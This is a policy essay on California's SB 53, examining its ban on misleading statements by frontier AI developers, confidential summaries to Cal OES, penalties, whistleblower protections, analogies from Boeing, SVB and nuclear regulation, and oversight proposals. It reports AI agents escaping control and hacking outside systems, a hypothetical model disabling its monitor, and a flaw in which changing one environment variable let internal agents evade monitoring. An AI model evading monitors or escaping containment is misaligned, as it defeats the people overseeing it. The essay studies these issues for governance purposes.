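California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from misleading anyone about catastrophic risk, and the ban very probably covers statements that only Cal OES will read. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a large developer, equal to 0.002% of annual revenue for one that takes in $50 billion. A bigger weakness is that hardly anyone outside the company could tell that a confidential summary was false.

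### Two bans and a defense

Section 22757.12(e), as the California Legislature enacted it, contains two bans:

- **Every frontier developer**, whatever its revenue, must not make statements that are "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risks its frontier models pose or how it manages them.
- **A large frontier developer** also must not make such a statement about how it implements or complies with its published framework.

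Neither ban applies to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely told the state that a monitor worked would have no defense if the company's engineers had already shown that it did not. The state does not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive, which helps because the person who writes a summary at a large company may never have seen the worst test result.

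SB 53 bans frontier developers of any size from lying about catastrophic risk, but the civil penalty in section 22757.15 applies only to large ones. The Legislature wanted to spare smaller developers paperwork, but that doesn't justify sparing them a fine for lying. The Attorney General might still be able to sue them under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that violate other laws.

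The Act does not define "materially". In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), the Supreme Court treated a false statement to the federal government as material if it could influence a decision by the body that received it. False statements in a summary should be able to meet that test, because a worrying summary could prompt questions from Cal OES or an investigation by the Attorney General. A developer might argue that they cannot, because Cal OES makes no decision about summaries. That argument would not be available if the Act gave Cal OES a decision to make.

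### Statements made in secret

The bans apply to "a statement" and do not require that it be public. A narrower rule was possible, since the clause on redactions applies only when a developer "publishes documents". The opening findings also call for accurate information for both "the government and the public". Nothing in the text limits the bans to claims made to customers, though a company could argue for that limit because they resemble consumer protection law, which mostly concerns such claims. The bans should therefore cover a false sentence in a quarterly summary and a false answer to a follow-up question, even if the developer was free to ignore the question.

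The Act is harder to apply to omissions, because it prohibits misleading statements and a company that says nothing has made no statement. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a federal securities rule covered half-truths but not pure omissions. The Court gave the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake, for whom telling the parents only about having had dessert is a half-truth and not telling them at all is a pure omission. A California court could easily read "misleading statement" in the Act the same way.

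Suppose a developer's assessment found that a model switched off its monitor in 4 of 200 trials:

| What the developer tells Cal OES | Likely result under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| "The model never switched off its monitor." | False statement |
| "The model passed our weapons and hacking tests, and we found no cause for concern." | Misleading half-truth |
| "The model passed our weapons and hacking tests." | Disputed; depends on whether a reader would take this as the whole assessment |
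| Nothing about this assessment | No false statement, but a breach of the duty to send a summary |
| Nothing, because the developer never ran the trials | Probably no violation, unless its framework promised them |

The violation in the fourth row offers a better way to deal with omissions. The Act also penalizes a large developer that fails to transmit "a compliant document", and the good-faith defense does not apply. The Attorney General could argue that a document leaving out the most alarming result is not a summary of the assessment. But the Act sets no minimum content for a summary, so a court would have to decide how much a company can leave out. A template from Cal OES would make these cases much easier to prove.

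The Act also does not clearly require corrections. If a developer truthfully reports in March that a model has no internet access, and its engineers connect the model in April, the March statement was not false when the developer made it. The state might not learn of the change until the next summary, or even then.

### What a false statement could cost

New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also copied California's ban on false or misleading statements. Its annual audit, which starts in 2028, may deter a false summary more than any fine.

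Federal law has harsher penalties for individuals. Under section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement to the federal government can go to prison for up to five years. The statute applies even to voluntary statements, so it would cover a lie told to federal officials under this year's voluntary arrangements. It also covers concealing a fact, but courts have generally required a legal duty to disclose it. The statute would not normally apply to a summary sent only to Cal OES.

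The table compares the maximum penalties for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue:

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 10.5 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | 10.5 minutes, then 32 minutes |
| US false statements law | $500,000 for a company, or twice the gain or loss; prison for individuals | 5 minutes at the fixed amount |
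| Defense Production Act | $10,000; up to a year in prison for individuals | 6 seconds |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide turnover, here $1.5 billion | 11 days |

The European Union is the only one of these jurisdictions that scales its fine to the size of the company. The fine also applies to "incomplete" answers to a formal request from the AI Office, so it covers omissions, a question SB 53 leaves open.

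SB 53's penalty applies per violation, so repeating a false claim in four quarterly summaries could cost $4 million a year. The European maximum is 375 times that amount.

A company deciding whether to hide a finding would compare the penalty with what it might lose by reporting the finding. A one-day delay to a product that brings in 1 percent of revenue would cost this developer about $1.4 million in sales, more than the maximum fine for one false summary. If the company thought it had a one in ten chance of getting caught, the expected fine would be $100,000. Damage to its reputation and the risk to the executives involved would matter far more than the fine.

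Those executives may face more risk in California than they would under SB 53 alone. A separate state law makes it a felony to knowingly file a false "instrument" with a public office, and in 2004 a California appeals court applied it to false fishing records that a boat captain had filed with the state. A prosecutor could argue that the law also covers a false internal-use summary, since SB 53 leaves other laws in force. No court appears to have considered that argument.

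### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

Boeing's dealings with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) over the 737 MAX show that a company can mislead even a regulator with the power to ground its product. The plane had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing admitted in a January 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department that the FAA staff who set pilot training requirements believed the software would act only in an unusual high-speed maneuver.

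In November 2016, two of Boeing's technical pilots learned that the company had extended MCAS, the 737 MAX's new flight-control software, to operate at much lower speeds. One of them, Mark Forkner, wrote to the other in a chat message that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". They did not correct the FAA's understanding. The FAA's 2017 report on pilot training left the software out, and so did airlines' manuals.

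Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The training staff did not learn that the software operated at low speeds until after the first crash. Boeing gave the chat messages to prosecutors in February 2019 but did not give them to the FAA until October.

The Justice Department described Boeing's deception as "misleading statements, half-truths, and omissions". It began with a description that the company's later changes had made untrue, a situation SB 53 does not clearly cover. Others at Boeing had told a different group of FAA officials about the change, so the agency had the information but the officials who needed it did not know. California could have the same problem if an incident report and a summary about the same model reached different staff.

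Boeing's criminal penalty was $243.6 million, based on what the company saved by avoiding simulator training for pilots. That was about 0.4 percent of its 2020 revenue, but 244 times SB 53's $1 million maximum for one violation. Most of the rest of the $2.5 billion settlement went to airlines and victims' families. Basing a penalty on what the company gained makes more sense than a fixed cap because it removes the profit from lying.

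It was harder to hold an individual responsible. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022. The Justice Department later found that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, but the department and the company reached a new settlement in 2025, and a judge dismissed the criminal case that November.

Unlike Boeing, which needed the FAA's approval, an AI developer needs nothing from Cal OES. It therefore has less reason to lie, though it might still want to avoid a lawsuit or keep a damaging fact from officials. More importantly, its false statements might be harder to discover. Investigators examined Boeing because planes had crashed, whereas a false summary about an internal model might have no visible consequences for years, if ever.

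### How a false summary might come to light

Cal OES could notice a contradiction itself. If a developer released a model in October and its public transparency report mentioned a danger missing from its September summary, the agency could ask why. New York's office could make the same comparison using its own copy of the summary. Neither comparison would reveal a false statement if the developer repeated it to everyone or never released the model.

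That leaves employees and subpoenas as the most likely routes.

**Employees.** SB 53 gives strong new protections to employees who qualify. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the Act or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists. If the employee proves that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins.

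Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made a report every month and tell officers and directors about the reports at least quarterly, excluding any executive accused in a report.

A covered employee is only someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety researcher qualifies, but an engineer who only uses an internal model and sees it evade a monitor may not. A lawyer who edits the summary may not qualify either. Contractors and outside testers are not employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

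The criticism is right about reports of dangers but overstated for reports of false statements. SB 53 preserves section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects employees in general when they report a suspected violation of law to a government agency. A materially false summary violates SB 53, so an engineer outside the safety team could report it and be protected. The same engineer would be much less secure reporting a dangerous model that the company had described accurately.

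SB 53's list of protected recipients omits Cal OES, even though it is the one agency certain to have the summary. An employee who wrote to Cal OES would have to rely on the older law for protection. Reporting to the Attorney General is safer, and that office can then get the summary for comparison. The immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials in confidence also helps the employee.

In practice, an employee can recognize a false statement only if they know what the company told the state. The person who ran a failed test and the person who wrote the summary may never see each other's work. A developer could fix this by showing each summary to the people who did the assessment before sending it to the state, but SB 53 does not require that.

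The Attorney General can use general investigative powers to subpoena documents that Cal OES has no express right to see. The legal standard is low. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), which California courts have followed, the Supreme Court accepted that an agency may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. The Attorney General could therefore ask each large developer for one underlying assessment a year and compare it with the summary, without suspecting anyone of a violation. This would need no new law and would deter misleading summaries more than a larger fine would.

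States without a reporting law can also investigate. In August 2026 the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena under the state's deceptive trade practices law, ordering OpenAI to appear and produce records about the Hugging Face breach. But a company can respond slowly, object or hand over very little, and the state then has to go to court.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect and concerned a published promise. In early February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage for such a model, and that OpenAI had released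 it without them.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. The company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed this model lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for the ability, so it had relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgment. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous.

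OpenAI's reading could help it under the ban on misleading statements, where good faith and reasonableness are a defense. It would help less against the separate charge of failing to comply with its own framework, because the Act provides no such defense there and a court would have to decide what the framework meant. OpenAI explained its reading in the model's safety report, but a company that writes its own rules should settle their meaning before releasing a model. If the explanation materially changed the framework, the Act required OpenAI to publish the revised version and justify the change within 30 days.

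The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. There appears to be no public record of any penalty under SB 53 since then.

The Midas Project could make its case because the framework and the safety report were both public. If OpenAI had kept the model for its own staff and described the same decision in a confidential summary, the group would have had nothing to compare.

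### California sues OpenAI

California announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September. At the end of that month, the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. This is California's first major lawsuit over the behavior of AI agents, and it seems to rest mainly on older laws.

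California alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law and that its practices are a public nuisance, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading the public as well as endangering it. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured people it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, and that it meanwhile missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped.

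The allegation that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing is based on what the company told the California Attorney General's office. The complaint's opening account does not define a loss of control, so the incidents may range from trivial to serious. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state as saying that the subpoenas produced public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

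If that is accurate, it is a poor sign for confidential reporting. Even with subpoenas, the state had obtained a count but little of the detail needed to judge it, and Cal OES has less power to demand that detail.

OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement quoted by Smalley, it pointed to its technical report, an independent report it had commissioned, and its notices to affected organizations. It also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it would keep sharing information with the Attorney General. The objection to being singled out has some basis, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar hacks, but it does not address the charge that OpenAI withheld details.

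The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, so SB 53 does not appear to be a separate ground for the suit. The state could still use a violation of SB 53 to show that OpenAI's practices were unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law. The state's allegation that OpenAI broke its own internal policies would fit that approach.

The older laws offer the state some advantages. SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty, but the state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, according to Lecher (2026) in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. Under the older laws, the state also does not have to prove that the company's statements concerned catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

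The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents once each against both defendants, the total would be $400,000. Courts can count far more violations when a company misleads the public. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. A false confidential summary has only a handful of readers, so counting violations the same way would produce a very small fine.

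## Whether regulators can oversee well with reports the public cannot see

A $1 million fine does little to deter a false summary that only a few officials will read, so oversight depends heavily on those officials noticing what is missing or alarming and acting on it. Supporters of confidential reporting expect companies to tell officials enough to make that possible. Critics expect officials to miss problems or act too late if nobody is watching them.

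### The case for secrecy

The first argument for confidentiality is that companies will be more candid, since they soften what the public will read. But a regulator can also hurt the company. SB 53 does not stop the state from using a truthful summary as evidence that a developer broke its own framework, and the Attorney General has already sued one developer. A company that fears legal action by the state more than bad press has little reason to be more candid in a confidential report.

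The 2027 filings will provide a rough test of whether secrecy encourages candor, because developers will probably start sending the same document to New York, where confidentiality rules are looser. If the summaries sent to California get vaguer that year, even though California's rules have not changed, secrecy was probably making developers somewhat more candid. Cal OES could also compare each confidential summary with the public transparency report on the same model. If both contain the same bad news, secrecy has not made the company more candid.

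Secrecy also keeps useful details from attackers and rivals. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that METR found in Anthropic's internal monitoring. Changing one environment variable, a setting that programs read as they run, made the system misclassify traffic from internal agents, so it was much less likely to monitor them. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. Publishing it before Anthropic fixed it could have shown an employee or a model how to avoid detection. Publishing it after the fix carries much less risk, so this argument often supports delaying publication better than it supports permanent secrecy.

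A developer could measure the danger of publishing a redacted summary by giving it to one group of hired attackers, giving a second group nothing, and comparing how often each gets past the safeguards. If the two groups did equally well, the developer would have little security reason to keep that version from the public.

The third argument is that companies will report earlier if a false alarm stays private. US financial rules seem to reflect this. A bank has 36 hours to notify its regulator in confidence after determining that it has had a serious computer incident, while a listed company has four business days to tell investors after deciding that a cyberattack is material. But companies can be slow to report even when they can do so privately. OpenAI waited about a month after finding the Medicare breach to warn Australia, though it could have sent a private warning immediately. To tell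 whether confidentiality leads to earlier reporting, regulators would need to know when each incident was discovered, which SB 53 does not require developers to report.

### The case against secrecy

Without publication, nobody outside state government can check a developer as the Midas Project checked OpenAI. Employees can fill part of this gap, but the amendments that made California's summaries confidential also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. California could test how much outside readers matter by releasing a few summaries of retired models and seeing whether researchers find errors that Cal OES missed.

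Confidential reports also make the regulator hard to check. If Cal OES received an alarming summary and did nothing, the public would have no way to know. Checking its work would require a record of what officials read, when they read it and what they did next. The California State Auditor, who has a broad right to examine agencies' confidential records, could probably review that record and publish conclusions without revealing any company's secrets. The Legislature could request such an audit now.

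Secrecy also prevents customers and investors from putting pressure on AI companies, although it is unclear how much pressure they would apply. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows. Jin and Leslie found in 2003 that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20 percent afterward, and their study became a standard argument for disclosure. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader reexamined the data in 2019 and found no reliable benefit, because a large salmonella outbreak was already fading when the grades were introduced. For AI, researchers could check whether business customers left OpenAI after it disclosed the Hugging Face breach, or demanded new safeguards in their contracts. I expect a weaker response to a finding about a model that no customer can use.

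Secrecy can also keep developers from learning from each other's failures. Models from Anthropic and Meta reached other companies through the same kind of problem in a test environment, and an early warning to every developer might have prevented one of those cases. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, finds that existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that well-designed transparency could improve that evidence. It would be useful to know how often one developer suffers a failure that another had already reported in confidence.

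Whether public or confidential reports reveal more problems depends partly on how much developers disclose and how much of it readers understand. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer knows of ten weaknesses. It would admit four in a public report, and outside readers would grasp the importance of three. In a confidential report it would admit eight. If officials recognized the importance of a quarter of those, they would catch two, one fewer than the public report's readers. If they recognized half, they would catch four, one more than those readers. The case for confidentiality therefore depends on how good the officials are. Under either system, reporting achieves little unless somebody fixes the problems it reveals.

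### What the Federal Reserve knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Bank examiners work almost entirely in secret. They rate each bank and list the problems it must fix, and federal rules generally forbid the bank from revealing either. In April 2023, seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) collapsed, the Federal Reserve made an exception and published a review of its supervision of the bank, along with letters its examiners had sent.

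SVB held deposits from technology companies and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

The examiners had seen many of the weaknesses:

| Date | What examiners found | What they did |
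|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2022 | Poor management of interest rate risk | Noted it in three annual examinations, but issued no formal finding until November 2022 |
| November 2021 | Weak plans for a sudden loss of deposits | Issued six findings, but kept the bank's overall rating at satisfactory |
| May 2022 | Weak board oversight, risk management and internal audit | Issued three findings |
| August 2022 | Management below the required standard | Lowered the rating and began preparing an informal enforcement agreement |
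| March 2023 | 31 findings still open, about three times the average for similar banks | Had not yet delivered the agreement when the bank failed |

The review gives several reasons for the delay. SVB's growth moved it to a different supervisory team with stricter standards, and the Fed gave the bank a long time to adjust. Staff spent months gathering more evidence and seeking agreement among themselves. They also told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before acting, although no written policy required it.

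Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the review, so the Fed was judging itself. Michelle Bowman, another board member, later complained that the other members had not reviewed it before publication. Still, the Fed had little reason to exaggerate its own failures, and the letters it released support the main account.

It is less certain that publicity would have saved the bank. SVB's published accounts already showed paper losses of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, almost as much as its equity of about $16 billion. A few investors raised the alarm, but most did nothing until the final days. Unlike the accounts, the 31 open findings would have shown that the bank's supervisors were worried and that the bank had not fixed the problems.

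The usual reason for keeping bank examiners' findings secret is that depositors might panic and cause the collapse that examiners are trying to prevent. This is probably the best reason for secrecy in banking, but it does not apply to AI developers, which have no depositors. The SVB case also suggests that more information alone is not enough. The Fed moved too slowly even though it had examiners inside the bank, full access to its records and the power to restrict its business, whereas Cal OES has only a summary and none of those powers.

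### Confidential ratings of nuclear plants

The US nuclear industry offers a more encouraging example. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes staff from other companies' plants to each site for around two weeks. The team rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the ratings and reports from the public but announces the ratings to the industry's chief executives in a closed meeting, so the head of a badly run plant hears its rating in front of competitors.

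A poor rating also costs a plant's owner money. The owners insure one another against property damage through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Federal law gives the owners another reason to watch each other, because the owner of each reactor can owe more than $100 million toward the damage from an accident at another company's plant.

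Nuclear plants' performance improved greatly. James Ellis, then INPO's head, told the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that a typical plant in the early 1980s had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year and produced 63 percent of its maximum output. By 2010 it typically had none and produced more than 91 percent.

INPO was not the only cause of the improvement. Over the same period, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, placed its own inspectors at every plant. Davis and Wolfram found in 2012 that selling plants in deregulated markets and merging their owners were associated with a roughly 10 percent improvement in operating performance. Output is also an imperfect measure of safety, and serious accidents are too rare to provide a better one. Because INPO's ratings are secret, outside researchers cannot test whether poorly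 rated plants later had more trouble.

Confidential ratings did not always work on their own. INPO criticized the management of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant, for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing letter, and the two top executives soon left. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, calls the NRC the "gorilla in the closet" because a public regulator's power to act on the same problems gave INPO's private criticism part of its weight.

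Both sets of inspectors could also miss problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The operator later admitted that employees had given the NRC false information about earlier inspections, and it agreed to pay $28 million.

In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold safety reports that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry group, had supplied voluntarily. INPO had argued that plant workers would speak less freely if the public could read what they said. The court accepted confidentiality as a way to keep such information flowing, but it did not measure how much more frankly workers spoke because of it.

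The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends reports on failures to every U.S. nuclear plant without publishing them, which shows that companies can learn from each other's failures without full publicity. California could share lessons from AI developers in the same way. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also publishes its own inspection reports and performance ratings for each plant. California has no equivalent public reporting for AI models used only internally, and no insurer uses the confidential summaries to set premiums.

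### What Cal OES can do with a summary

Cal OES mainly prepares for and responds to wildfires, earthquakes and floods. Its cybersecurity center tracks hacking threats to the state, which is useful experience for handling an escaped agent, but judging whether a test would reveal a deceptive model takes a different skill. The agency has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, but the number of people working on the summaries does not appear to be public.

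Reading them should not take many people. If five developers each file four summaries a year, and a specialist spends two weeks on each one, the work takes 40 weeks, or roughly one person's working year. A reader with that much time could:

1. compare the summary with the developer's previous one, its public framework and its transparency reports;
2. compare it with other developers' summaries, which no outside researcher can do;
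3. ask the developer to explain a gap or a worrying result;
4. refer a suspicious summary to the Attorney General, who can subpoena the assessment.

The second task is the most valuable. If three developers independently reported that models had escaped through the same kind of software service, Cal OES would know they shared a weakness before any of them did. It could warn every developer in general terms, without revealing what any one company wrote.

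If Cal OES reads a truthful summary and decides that the model is too dangerous to use, it cannot forbid internal use, require a new safeguard or make the developer wait for approval. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the state legislature, described California's existing duties as largely about reporting when it examined a proposed measure to create a commission that could regulate frontier companies. As an emergency agency, Cal OES can still prepare for trouble, for instance by warning utilities about a type of cyberattack, which is worthwhile but does not reduce the danger inside the company.

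Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue that California needs stronger capacity to evaluate models and better information on serious incidents. They are right, but more experts would help only up to a point. An expert reading a two-page summary may notice that something is missing but cannot tell what it is, so California needs someone who can see the underlying work.

### Who could check the reports

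Several proposals would put someone in that position or give the state power to act. Charnock and colleagues, from the research group GovAI and other institutions, want independent evaluators inside the companies. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) covers two California laws signed in September, SB 813 and AB 1405. California's governor announced further recommendations in November. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) sets out a federal disclosure plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that criticized using SB 53 as a national model.

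| Proposal | Who sees what | What becomes public | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessment | Independent evaluators see internal systems, staff and documents, much as employees do | Detailed reports at least every quarter, with limited redactions | Participation is voluntary, so a company can refuse or withdraw |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors see what their client shows them | State standards and a registry of auditors | No developer has to commission an audit |
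| November recommendations | Independent testers examine models at every stage | Undecided | The state would need expertise it has not yet built |
| ARI's disclosure plan | A federal regulator sees quarterly figures on automated AI research and can inspect the records behind them | Combined reports, and summaries for one category | Outsiders still could not check the most informative figures |

Embedded assessment comes closest to what bank examiners do. Evaluators would work in the developer's offices, with the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. They would study how the company monitors its internal agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models behave deceptively. Charnock and colleagues recommend permanent assessment because a developer changes its models and tools too often for annual visits to be enough.

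The evaluator would control the public report. The developer could remove sensitive details but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the evaluator would state whether any redaction affected the conclusions. Serious unresolved problems would go to the company's board and, if other measures failed, to the government. This addresses the problem of secret summaries well, because readers would learn what an independent evaluator thought of evidence they could not see.

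Trials of embedded evaluators have so far been small. One METR employee carried out the first, at Anthropic. In the second, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, but they could not query the model involved or reach the relevant infrastructure data directly. They had so many records to analyze that they had to hand much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's promise is for an ongoing arrangement.

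Developers worry about trade secrets, because a visitor may overhear a conversation or see a project unrelated to the review. Supervised devices, restrictions on what leaves the building and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor would reduce that risk. The legal risk is harder to remove. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A court could also order the disclosure of an evaluator's notes, which could leave a company that invites scrutiny worse off than one that refuses it.

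Charnock and colleagues mention that a contract could let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes. That would make companies more willing to start, but it would also let them leave when the public most needs the report. A law requiring every large developer to take part would be better, because it would apply equally to competitors and prevent them from withdrawing.

Anthropic has proposed something similar for federal law, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). An independent evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, question the company, and publish a review of the report's reasoning and redactions. For internal-use summaries, California could have the evaluator compare each summary with the full assessment and publish a short opinion on whether the summary was fair.

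SB 813 and AB 1405 begin to create an auditing profession. As SB 813 stood in June, a seven-member state commission would write two sets of published standards, one for complying with the law and a higher one for companies that want to show they exceed it. Auditors with proven expertise could qualify as "independent verification organizations" and assess companies against the higher standard. AB 1405 sets up a registry of auditors and rules to keep them independent.

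Neither law requires a developer to open its files. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes the SB 813 scheme as voluntary, and the June text created no liability solely for missing one of the commission's standards. Technology trade associations still opposed the bill. The registry does not have to be fully running until January 1, 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. That is a year after Illinois's audit duty begins, but the governor has ordered agencies to move faster.

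The laws could still be useful, because Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors. A developer could use California's register to choose an auditor for its Illinois audit, and to choose the auditors it has promised the White House it will hire. But it could still pick the most lenient firm on the register.

The November recommendations would require independent oversight. The state would set baseline standards, and outside testers would examine companies' models during training and development, before any release, and during deployment. Companies would need tested plans for containing and shutting down a model, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the shutdown idea revives part of the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

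California's Government Operations Agency wrote the recommendations after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study. The recommendations are not law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

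A shutdown power would finally let the state act on an alarming report. It could also do harm if officials used it on weak evidence, since a company may rely on the same model to run its security systems. Officials could not enforce the proposed cap on recursive self-improvement, which would limit how far AI may design its successors, without knowing how much of that work AI already does. SB 53 does not require a summary to include this information. The Legislature should decide what developers must measure and report before it sets a cap.

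ARI's plan would supply those measurements to a federal regulator. It would apply to developers that have started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each quarter, they would report how much of their computing power goes to AI research that runs without human direction and what share of the results a person checks. They would also have to report any material change in the automation of research within four business days of discovering it. The schedule is modeled on the quarterly and urgent filings that listed companies make to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

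The filings would be confidential, with public summaries only for the category on safety, evaluation and oversight. The regulator would also publish reports that combine companies' data, and it could examine any company whose filing looked suspicious. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. That promise addresses the weakness in California's argument for candor, because it would protect an honest company from the regulator, while confidentiality would protect it from the public.

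A company could still game the measure. If an engineer approves hundreds of AI-written changes an hour, that may count as human review even though the engineer understands almost none of them. ARI anticipates this by also asking whether people have enough time and information to judge the work. Answering that question takes judgment, so the plan's examiners matter more than its forms.

ARI models those examiners on the Federal Reserve teams that permanently supervise the largest banks. Given Silicon Valley Bank's failure, Congress should add a deadline by which examiners must act on a serious finding or explain in writing why they have not, and an inspector general should publish how often examiners miss the deadline. The plan needs an act of Congress. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on ARI's framework in October, when the administration's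 AI task force was still working out how the government should deal with developers.
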